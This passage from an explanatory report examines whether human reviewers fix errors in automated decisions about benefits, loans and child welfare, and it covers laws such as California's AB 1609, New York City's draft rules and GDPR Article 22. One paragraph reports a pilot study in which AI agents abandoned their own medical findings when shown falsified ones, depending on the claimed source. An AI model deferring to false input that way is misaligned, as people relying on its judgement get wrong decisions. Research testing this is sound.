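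These figures are some of the best evidence for the agency's approach. With fewer employees, it answered more calls and seems to have shortened callers' waits. But like the answer rate on HMRC's Child Benefit line, the figures don't show whether a caller whose payment had stopped got it back. Employees may also be taking two calls from someone who would previously have needed only one.

### The missing measure of lost benefits

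In Indiana and around the closed Social Security offices, researchers measured how many people received benefits, but not what happened to those who lost them, such as whether they went hungry or put off medical treatment.

The SSA's telephone figures don't show how many eligible people gave up on a claim, or lost a payment they could have kept, because of the staff cuts or the bot. The inspector general did not examine this or audit the work that field offices had to put aside while their employees answered the 800 number. SSA managers said they had been monitoring appointments and walk-in service and had found no major problems so far.

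Faster disability decisions are also inconclusive evidence. The agency took an average of 195 days to process an initial disability claim between October 2025 and April 2026, compared with 230 days in the same months two years earlier. Pending claims fell by almost a third. Employees may have worked more efficiently, but the backlog would also shrink if people who needed help stopped applying, as they did when offices closed.

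The 16% fall followed office closures, so it does not predict what will happen at today's agency, which has kept offices open, offers more services online and answers the phone faster than it did in 2024. Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing field offices that lost a large share of their staff with offices that lost few. They would need to know how many people near each office applied for disability benefits and how many were accepted. If applications fell and acceptances fell even more, as they did in Deshpande and Li's study, shorter phone waits would not have made up for the lost help.

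## What changes when a person reviews the computer's decision

People who ask for a human usually expect the reviewer to find and correct a mistake. Researchers have tested this by comparing reviewed decisions with those that software made alone, and by watching what reviewers do when the software is wrong. Reviewers correct some errors, but they also replace some correct decisions with wrong ones. Even a more accurate decision doesn't always favor the person who asked for the review.

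### Random checks at LendingClub

LendingClub, an American company through which investors lent money to individuals online, used an algorithm to set interest rates. Employees then verified some applications by hand. They might ask an employer's human resources department to confirm that the borrower worked there, according to a student essay published by Harvard D3.

Lenders usually review the applications that look doubtful, so reviewed borrowers tend to be riskier whether or not the review changes anything. But LendingClub also picked some borrowers for verification at random. *Second Opinions*, by Woo, Kim and Ryu, uses these random checks to find out what the reviewers changed. It groups borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, using loans from 2007 to 2020, and compares those whom employees verified with those they didn't. Within each group, any difference in interest rates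 should come from the review.

The reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher rates, and the size of the increase helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm had forecast. The higher rates may have made the loans harder to repay, or the reviewers may have spotted risks that the algorithm missed. Woo and colleagues used a shock to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate the two explanations, and concluded that it was mostly the second.

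Suppose the algorithm offers a borrower 12%, but a reviewer learns that her job ends in three months and raises the rate to 15%. If 15% is the right price for her risk, the algorithm's mistake was in her favour, and she would have been better off without the review.

If the algorithm's rates were right on average, a well-informed reviewer should lower some and raise others, leaving the average about the same. Since the average rose, either the algorithm generally set rates too low or the reviewers were too cautious. Woo and colleagues think caution played a part, because a reviewer may suffer more for a loan that goes bad than for one that costs the borrower too much.

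For example, suppose a reviewer thinks the right rate for a borrower is between 10% and 14%, with every value equally likely. Her best guess is 12%. But if charging too little is three times as bad for her as charging too much by the same amount, she does best to add a percentage point to protect herself, even though she has learned nothing new about the borrower. At 13%, the chance that she has charged too little is only one in four.

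The comparison may not be perfectly random. The Harvard essay cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification never completed it because they did not respond. Those who responded may have differed from the unchecked borrowers, perhaps because they needed the money more.

### When lenders' overrides help

Loan officers at a company in Zhejiang, China, lent more on average than an AI model recommended, and at lower interest rates. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model first recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then met the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. The average loan was 161,846 yuan, compared with the 126,947 the model had recommended, and the average interest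 rate was 14.5% instead of 18.2%.

The researchers estimate that the lender's average profit was about 9% higher than it would have been under the model's recommendations. But on about 43% of the loans, the officer's changes made the lender worse off. The estimate assumes borrowers would have been equally likely to repay on the model's terms. It also leaves out rejected applicants, because privacy law barred the company from keeping their records, so it can't show whether officers turned away people who deserved a loan.

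Officers contributed more when their notes recorded facts that rarely appear in a database, such as a relative's willingness to help with repayments or the circumstances of a lawsuit. They contributed less when they shared a hometown with the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues and needed to catch up. Talking to an officer lets applicants explain their circumstances, but it can also allow favouritism.

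Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the effect of human discretion in a randomised experiment on 428 companies that sold goods to other businesses on credit. All of them used software that scored their customers and recommended credit limits. From December 2018, half also got a slider that let them raise or lower a limit. These companies made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, while their total lending stayed about the same.

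Over the next three months, customers of the companies with the slider showed better payment behaviour and credit scores. The improvement in credit risk came only from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For other customers, the sellers apparently knew nothing useful that the software didn't. Where several sellers competed for the same customer, the slider led to riskier lending but also to more orders later. A seller who wants an order has a reason to be generous, just as a LendingClub reviewer who feared blame had a reason to be strict. (Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that provided the software.)

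In both settings, the reviewers brought in outside facts. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) examined whether people can also tell from the software's reasoning that it is wrong. In a field experiment, evaluators worked with an algorithm on loan applications. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

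Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases. Evaluators made the results worse when they disagreed with it too often. Their *overrides*, in which they replaced the algorithm's answer with their own, helped mainly when its reasons seemed to contradict each other or the facts of the case. In an invented example, software refuses a shopkeeper because of unstable income but also lists ten years of steady deposits in her favour.

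Evaluators who saw the reasons did not disagree with the computer much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree. They rejected fewer qualified applicants without approving significantly more people who later defaulted. In another field experiment, with an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators did best when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. This combination also reduced gender bias.

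None of this justifies going back to human lending. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process, though the two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. Giving a person the final say doesn't have to remove this advantage. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a banker at a large European savings bank had the final say over an AI's investment advice, and the findings went against the worry that she would override it inefficiently.

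### Child-welfare workers and faulty risk scores

A lender can judge its reviewers by whether loans get repaid. Child-protection agencies have no measure that simple, and they can do harm both by investigating an innocent family and by ignoring a child in danger.

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its hotline workers software that scored each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The highest scores on one part of the model carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss those reports. A technical fault then fed some wrong data into the model, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and checked whether the workers had followed the wrong ones.

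Workers often did not follow the displayed score when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. The workers could hear the caller and open the original records, which were still correct. They seem to have noticed dangers that the displayed score did not reflect.

The results are less encouraging for families that the software wrongly flagged. Workers investigated 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it only because of the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no equally clear evidence that workers corrected scores that were too high, except among the highest scores. Laura, whom a name match had wrongly identified as a property owner, also needed someone to dismiss a false alarm, but these workers were better at noticing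 risks that the software had missed. Caution may explain part of the difference, because a worker has far more to fear from dismissing a report about a child who is later hurt than from ordering a needless visit.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, is much more pessimistic about reviewers. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that most research finds people unable to do what the policies ask. London police officers checking matches from a facial recognition system, for example, judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms' advice, detaining defendants whom the software had recommended releasing. Green mentions the Allegheny study as contrary evidence.

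His larger worry is that a human reviewer makes bad software look safe, and that frontline employees then take the blame for a system their managers chose. He proposes requiring an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before it uses an algorithm.

Two newer randomised trials in child protection are more encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) covers 4,681 reports that teams of about five social workers discussed each morning. For a random selection of families, the team could see an algorithm's risk score. Children in these families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and drew their attention to what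 had changed.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, they arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest risk, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed.

These trials added an algorithm to human decisions, whereas a person appealing a refusal wants a human added to a computer's decision. Grimon and Mills could only estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, because an algorithm-only group was neither legal nor practical. They concluded that workers using the algorithm probably did better than the algorithm would have done by itself. This weakens Green's general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. His demand for evidence in advance still seems sensible, because the London police officers and the social workers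 were both "humans in the loop" but got very different results.

### Trusting the computer too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it. Experience only partly protects against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

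Pathologists estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples deferred to the AI less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected an error in 29 of these and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments.

Some of this also happens when the earlier judgement comes from a person. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the medical advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate whichever label it had. A colleague's note describing a customer as suspicious may influence a bank employee in the same way as a computer's risk score.

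Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and override a correct output. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, which reports an experiment at the European Commission, found both mistakes in the same group of people. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. Some had no AI. Others got recommendations from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans.

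The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. Human oversight did not stop the discrimination, even though the researchers had warned participants that relying on the discriminatory AI might lead them to discriminate.

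Yet participants didn't follow either AI closely. When the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and on average they earned no more with an AI than without one. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences about applicants. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's in-house policy group, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

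*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake news. When an AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. They were more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one. But these people already had an opinion of their own, while someone reviewing a stopped benefit normally starts from the computer's answer. For that reviewer, automation bias, or trusting the computer too much, is probably the greater danger.

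### Facts, time, authority and feedback

A reviewer who sees only the data the software used can disagree with its decision but has little basis for making a better one. Allegheny's workers had the correct records, the Chinese loan officers had a conversation, and Grimon and Mills think their teams succeeded partly because they had information the algorithm lacked. LendingClub's reviewers may also have had extra facts, since a call to an employer can turn up things that never reach the loan data, although Woo and colleagues believe these reviewers did better than the algorithm with the same information. HMRC employees suspended Child Benefit without looking at wage records, so their review could add little to the computer's decision.

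Checking facts takes time and effort. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. The Chinese officers added less value at the busiest hours and around national holidays, when they were probably tired. Time pressure seems to have led to larger errors when the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave in to wrong advice, though it did not make them give in more often.

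In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a formal model to argue that people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI improves, so a person working with a better AI can get worse results. If software makes one mistake in 200 cases, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.5% of the time. Her manager may praise her for speed, but the person whose case the software got wrong gets no review. An employer could guard against this by adding a few old cases with known errors to her work and checking whether she catches them.

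Reviewers also need permission to act on what they find. Allegheny's workers dismissed about a third of the reports labelled mandatory, but each dismissal needed a supervisor's approval. If supervisors had routinely refused, the workers' better information would not have helped the families. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending in Germany, warns against making employees liable for automated decisions they have no means to influence. It also suggests making the handling of special cases a separate job from correcting the software's routine recommendations.

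Permission to overrule the computer isn't enough if the reviewer puts the employer first. In interviews after the Commission's experiment, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A customer who hopes a sympathetic bank employee will take her side should expect the employee to do this too, at least to some extent.

The participants also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The Chinese lender offers some evidence on what happens when reviewers do face the results. In July 2024 it began to judge its officers explicitly on the quality of their loans, including defaults, as well as the number. Officers then made better use of what they learned from applicants, and conflicts of interest did less damage. But tiredness and distrust of the algorithm did more damage, possibly because officers under closer scrutiny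 interfered more.

If a loan officer approves someone who then defaults, the lender finds out within months, but if she refuses someone who would have repaid, it never finds out. An officer who learns only from defaults will tend to become stricter, even if she already refuses too many people. To detect mistaken refusals, the lender would have to approve a few of the people it normally refuses and see whether they repay. A benefits agency has the same problem, because it can't tell whether a person who gave up on a claim was eligible.

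### Why reversal rates mislead

Agencies and banks often cite appeals as a source of feedback. The *reversal rate* is the share of appeals in which the reviewer changes the decision (36% for British complaints about closed accounts, for example). It can be a poor guide to the share of decisions that were wrong.

Suppose two agencies each refuse 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. At both agencies, reviewers reverse 75% of the wrong refusals that are appealed and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones. The only difference is that the first agency takes appeals by phone, while the second requires a long form and old payslips, so few people appeal there unless their case is strong.

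| | Easy to appeal | Hard to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 600 | 100 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 1,400 | 100 |
| Wrong refusals reversed | 450 | 75 |
| Right refusals reversed by mistake | 70 | 5 |
| Reversal rate | 26% | 40% |
| Share of all wrong refusals corrected | 45% | 7.5% |

The two agencies make equally many mistakes, but a journalist who compared their reversal rates would think the second made worse decisions. If the second agency replied that it was right more than 99% of the time because reviewers had overturned only 80 of its 10,000 refusals, it would also be wrong, since 900 of the people it wrongly refused never appealed. As Green points out, a right to human review relies on people to ask for help after they have been harmed, and many of them lack both the means and the knowledge to do so.

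The reversal rate also depends on the reviewers. If the first agency's reviewers became lazy and reversed only 15% of the wrong refusals, its rate would fall from 26% to 8%, and a manager might mistakenly report that decisions had improved. A low rate can therefore come from good software, bad reviewers, or many hopeless appeals.

Checking a random sample of the people who never came back would show more, as it would with complaints that end with a bot. If the second agency picked 500 people at random from the 9,800 who didn't appeal, about 46 of them would have been wrongly refused. Even if reviewers missed a quarter of these errors, they would still find far more than 99% accuracy allows. But they would have to collect the missing facts themselves, because people who never appealed have sent no evidence.

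### A second AI as the reviewer

Agencies review random samples because none can afford to have people review every decision. An AI reviewer could examine all 10,000 refusals without fatigue. Whether it would find the mistakes depends largely on how independent it is.

Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In all 10 datasets, this was more accurate than showing a person the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, which adds to the cost.

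The gain comes from cases in which the AI correctly disagrees with the first person. On average, in 1,000 cases, the AI would disagree with her and be right in about 210, and disagree and be wrong in about 130. When people see the AI's advice and decide for themselves, they get about 71 cases right where the AI is right and 104 where it is wrong, or 175 in total. The tie-breaker gets about 149 right where the AI is right and 61 where it is wrong, or 210 in total.

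So the procedure does better overall but worse when the AI is wrong. People often get the same cases wrong as an AI does, and the tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. A wrongly refused person's case is one the AI got wrong. A fresh opinion on the same file may therefore improve an agency's average but still be a poor way to correct her refusal. She needs a reviewer who finds the facts missing from the file.

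The same applies when a second AI reviews the decision. Suppose the first system wrongly refuses 100 people, and the second is right in 90% of cases. The second would catch about 90 of the 100 mistakes if the two systems' errors were unrelated, but might catch almost none if both relied on the same false record. A second model that read Laura's file would have found two houses in her name and also classified her as too rich for benefits. To clear her, it would have needed permission to check information outside the file.

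An AI reviewer may also defer to whoever made the original decision. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* tested whether AI agents that had stated a position on a medical image would defend it or give it up when shown a false finding. How far the agents deferred depended on the supposed source of the finding. This was a pilot study in medicine, so a benefits agency would need its own test. The agency could show the AI the same files with the original decision attributed to a clerk, a computer or nobody, and check whether its answers changed. It could also hide the original decision until the AI had reached its own.

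Even an excellent AI reviewer would work for the institution that made the mistake. A bank that profits from making appeals difficult could choose a strict reviewer or ignore a fair one. An AI acting for the customer would not have this conflict. It could find the customer's old payslips, work out which rule the bank had misapplied, write the appeal and wait on hold. McKenzie observed that bank customers often have to sound like professionals to get results, and an AI could help almost anyone do that.

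AI assistants would also greatly increase the number of appeals. If they appealed all 10,000 refusals at the second agency, the same reviewers would correct 750 of the 1,000 wrong refusals instead of 75. The reviewers would also mistakenly reverse 450 correct refusals, and at $25 a review, the agency's bill would rise from $5,000 to $250,000. The agency might respond by using AI reviewers, or by making appeals harder for both people and AI assistants.

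The customer's AI would also get stuck if the letter, like many of the SSA's, didn't identify the property. The AI could ask the agency for the record, but somebody there would have to agree to send it.

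## Laws that promise a person, and what that person must be able to do

An employee can correct a wrong decision only if she has the facts, the time and the permission to change it. Laws that promise customers a human rarely guarantee all three. Some only let the customer reach a person, while others entitle the customer to have a person review the decision.

To compare these laws, suppose Ana applies online for a loan of 10,000 dollars, euros or pounds, depending on where she lives. She has always paid her debts, but a credit reporting agency has added a stranger's unpaid bill to her file. The agency gives her a low score, and the bank's software refuses the loan because of it. Ana needs the agency to remove the bill and the bank to reconsider.

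### California's 15 minutes

California's AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 28, 2026, gives customers access to a human agent. It applies from January 1, 2027, according to *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. The law therefore applies to Ana's bank if it is that large, but not to small lenders or government agencies.

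During business hours, these companies must let customers ask for an employee on every customer service channel, for example by saying "agent" or choosing it from a menu. The company must then make a "good faith effort" to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. Once she reaches an employee, the company must try not to keep her waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail.

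The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person, including a contractor, who provides customer service or support for the company. It doesn't specify what this person must be able to do. In a June letter opposing the bill, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, joined other business groups in asking whether any live employee would satisfy the rule or only one able to resolve the problem. Lawmakers did not add an answer, and on a plain reading any employee would satisfy it.

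Ana's bank could therefore comply without helping her. If she asks for a human at 10 on Monday morning, the bank can book a call for 9:30 on Tuesday. During that call, it can put her on hold for ten minutes, transfer her to a colleague for another ten, and then tell her that nobody there can change a credit decision.

The final text also exempts credit reporting agencies, so it does not help Ana reach the company that made the mistake. But the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires the nationwide agencies to give people who obtain their files a toll-free number staffed during normal business hours, although it sets no limit on the wait. Hospitals are exempt for most of their communications, as are phone and water companies that comply with certain state service rules.

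Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, so a customer cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law doesn't specify whether every delayed call is a separate violation. If a bank kept 1,000 callers waiting too long, it might owe as much as $9,995,000 if each call counted, or $5,000 if a court treated them all as one violation. It might also owe nothing, because a missed deadline is not enough to prove a violation. A company meets the law's good-faith requirement by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed and intended to achieve compliance.

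Prosecutors don't have to bring cases. A legislative analysis in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) estimated that enforcement would cost the state's Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if it hired staff to pursue cases, and probably nothing if it didn't pursue any.

### From five minutes to a good-faith effort

A regional branch of the Communications Workers of America, a labour union, sponsored the bill, according to *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026), from Zbur's office. The original March version was much stricter. It would have given companies five minutes to connect a customer to a person and limited total hold time to ten minutes. Companies that sold online would have had to offer a phone line from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day. They would also have needed a process for complaints from customers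 who could not reach anyone.

The unions said that bots trapped customers in loops and left complicated problems unsolved, and that companies were using them to replace workers who could do better. A law that requires companies to employ people suits a union, but that doesn't make their first argument wrong. Zbur, who wrote the bill, said that customers deserve a human who can "understand their situation and help solve the problem". The text he proposed regulated how fast that human had to answer.

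The California Bankers Association was among the opponents and signed CalChamber's letter, which argued that strict time limits would make employees hurry, causing more mistakes and weakening data security. The letter also warned that companies could no longer put urgent calls first. For example, if a customer called a bank about a card that had just been stolen while 20 people were waiting to ask about opening hours, a five-minute limit might force the bank to answer all 20 before her. This objection was strong against the March version but is weaker against the final law, because the bank can offer the other 20 an appointment.

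Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) likewise called the five-minute rule too rigid and said gaps in enforcement undermined the bill's goals.

In April Zbur changed the limit to 15 minutes, extended the total time on hold to an hour and required only a good-faith effort. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) describes this last change as "significantly reducing the compliance burden". The April amendments also removed the complaints process. Later amendments removed a duty to estimate the wait and the customer's right to choose between phone, text and email. Amendments in late June added the exemption for credit reporting agencies.

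The final law is stricter than the March version in one respect, because it allows punishment for a single violation rather than only for a "pattern or practice" of them. CalChamber had asked lawmakers to lower the fines, give companies a chance to fix a first violation, and reserve the higher fines for repeated or wilful ones. The Assembly approved the final version by 58 votes to 18.

Fifteen minutes is still longer than many people will wait. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Of that 81%, only 16% would wait 11 minutes or more. People with a frozen account or a refused loan would probably wait longer than those with an ordinary question, but the survey better supports a limit shorter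 than the one California adopted.

### New York City's draft rules

Three weeks after Newsom signed the law, New York City proposed its own rules, which would apply to old phone menus as well as AI. A business would have to tell customers at the start that they were not dealing with a human, and failing to do so would be a deceptive trade practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. The business would also have to help customers in a "reasonable and timely manner" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

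Brinsa explains that under New York City's draft rule, the city would presume that a business is breaking the rules if its automated system offers no way to reach a person, though the business could try to prove otherwise. A business could comply by letting customers join a queue in a single step, such as pressing 0, and telling them the estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, it could instead offer one of several alternatives, including a contact form, an email address or a callback within a stated time. The draft is therefore more flexible than Gold (2026) suggests in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, which describes it as requiring a quick connection to a human when a bot can't do what the customer asks.

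At least once a year, businesses would have to count how many automated contacts they resolved without transferring the customer to a human, and how many came from someone who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. If a bank counts 6,000 of 10,000 contacts as resolved by its bot, that figure is less impressive when 3,000 of the 10,000 came from people trying again. The repeat count would still exclude customers who gave up or waited more than 72 hours to try again.

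The records would not show whether the employee corrected the charge either, as Brinsa points out. They distinguish customers who reached a person from those who joined a queue or received an alternative. If Ana pressed 0 and spoke to someone who could do nothing, the bank would record that she had reached a person.

The financial penalties are better suited than California's to companies that profit from hassle. Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for repeat offenders, which is little money for a large bank, but violators would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed. In the earlier example of a bot that made 150 people abandon valid claims, restitution could recover the $15,000 the firm saved in refunds.

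The city cites a 2023 survey by the research company Gartner, in which chatbot users succeeded with 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Current bots understand such disputes much better, but they still need permission to issue refunds. The draft would also bar companies from blaming their software as a defense against any violation of the consumer and worker protection rules that the agency enforces.

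None of this is law yet. Public comments are open until December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale, in its advice to businesses, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), expects more aggressive enforcement from the city's consumer agency, so the rules may matter more than the small fines suggest.

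### A European right to an explanation from a person

The European Union's Directive 2023/2673, whose rules have applied since June 19, 2026, covers financial services contracts that companies make with consumers at a distance, such as online. If the company uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, the customer can ask for a human before she signs and, in justified cases, afterwards. That person must speak the language in which the company gave the customer information about the contract.

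The purpose is to help the customer understand the product. Someone choosing an investment might ask what happens if she needs the money early, and the employee must be able to explain this, but he doesn't need the power to lower a fee or reverse a refusal. When another EU law has its own rules on explaining a product, those rules apply instead, as they do for most consumer loans. This directive therefore does little for Ana.

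The right to ask for a human might help a customer whose account the bank has frozen, if she could persuade the bank that her case was justified. She would then be entitled to an explanation of her contract, but the secrecy of suspicion reports could limit what else the employee could tell her.

### Article 22 and a refused loan

The EU's main law on human review is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Unlike California's law, the GDPR covers public agencies as well as companies of any size.

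A bank may decide by software alone only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the customer, she has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the human reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the customer provides. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they describe almost exactly what was missing when staff at Laura's local office told her they could do nothing.

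Ana could therefore send the bank proof that the unpaid bill belongs to somebody else and ask for a human to review the refusal. The bank would have to consider her evidence, but it could still refuse the loan. It would normally have a month to tell her what it had done about her request, or three in complicated cases. She could also demand that the credit agency correct her file.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if an employee approves each refusal, the bank can argue that a human made the decision and the article doesn't apply. Under the guidelines, a token gesture is not enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023 in a case about Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its employees were involved in the decisions, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.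 Reviewers who see only the computer's output can add very little, so courts have good reason to ask what the employee checked.

### When the score is the decision

Ana's bank might also argue that it only used someone else's score, while the agency that produced the score might say it only calculated a number. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her in general terms how its scoring worked but kept the details secret.

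SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank didn't know how the score was calculated.

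The ruling makes it harder for two companies to create an accountability sink between them. An applicant may keep their rights against the agency even if a bank employee signs whatever the score suggests. But "draws strongly" is open to interpretation. A bank that weighs the score against income, savings and a conversation with the applicant may fall outside the ruling, and Ana could find it hard to prove how much the score mattered.

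In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her finances too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be.

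That kind of explanation resembles technical recourse, and Ana's case shows its limits. The agency could truthfully tell her she would have got a higher score with one fewer unpaid bill. But if she has several old accounts, she may not realise the bill belongs to a stranger unless she also sees the creditor's name. The GDPR gives her a right to a copy of her data, so she should ask for that as well as the explanation.

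The company in the Austrian case also claimed that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court said that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she can see.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Under the current text, a bank has to show that an automated decision is necessary for the contract, and customers can argue that it isn't if an employee could have decided instead. The proposal would allow automated decisions under the contract exception even if a human could have made them. Customers would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the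 change.

This change would matter less to Ana than it sounds, because she could still ask for a review even if the bank automated its refusals more confidently. It would most affect people who never ask, since the first decision is usually final for them.

### A new right for borrowers

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further than Article 22 for the loans it covers, generally non-mortgage loans of up to €100,000. Its rules have applied since November 20, 2026. When a lender's assessment of a borrower *involves* automated processing of her data, she can obtain human intervention. The directive defines this as a right to a clear explanation, to express her point of view, and to request a review of both the assessment and the loan decision.

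"Involves" covers many cases that "solely" leaves out. Suppose software gives Ana a low score and a loan officer reads her file for two minutes before refusing her. Under Article 22, she and the bank might argue about whether those two minutes made it a human decision. That question doesn't matter under the directive, because software took part in the assessment.

The lender must also tell a refused applicant that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result. If it refused her because of information in a credit database, it must name the database and the categories of data it considered. Ana would then know where to look for the mistake. She could get the agency to correct it and ask the bank to review the refusal using the corrected file.

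A directive takes effect through national laws, so the details depend on where Ana lives. This one doesn't set a deadline for the review or require a reviewer who had no part in the first decision. A bank could give the review to the same loan officer, as the New Zealand bank did when Poppy complained about losing her account.

### Britain's revised rules

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but Parliament replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. A British bank no longer has to show that an automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, although it still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as medical records.

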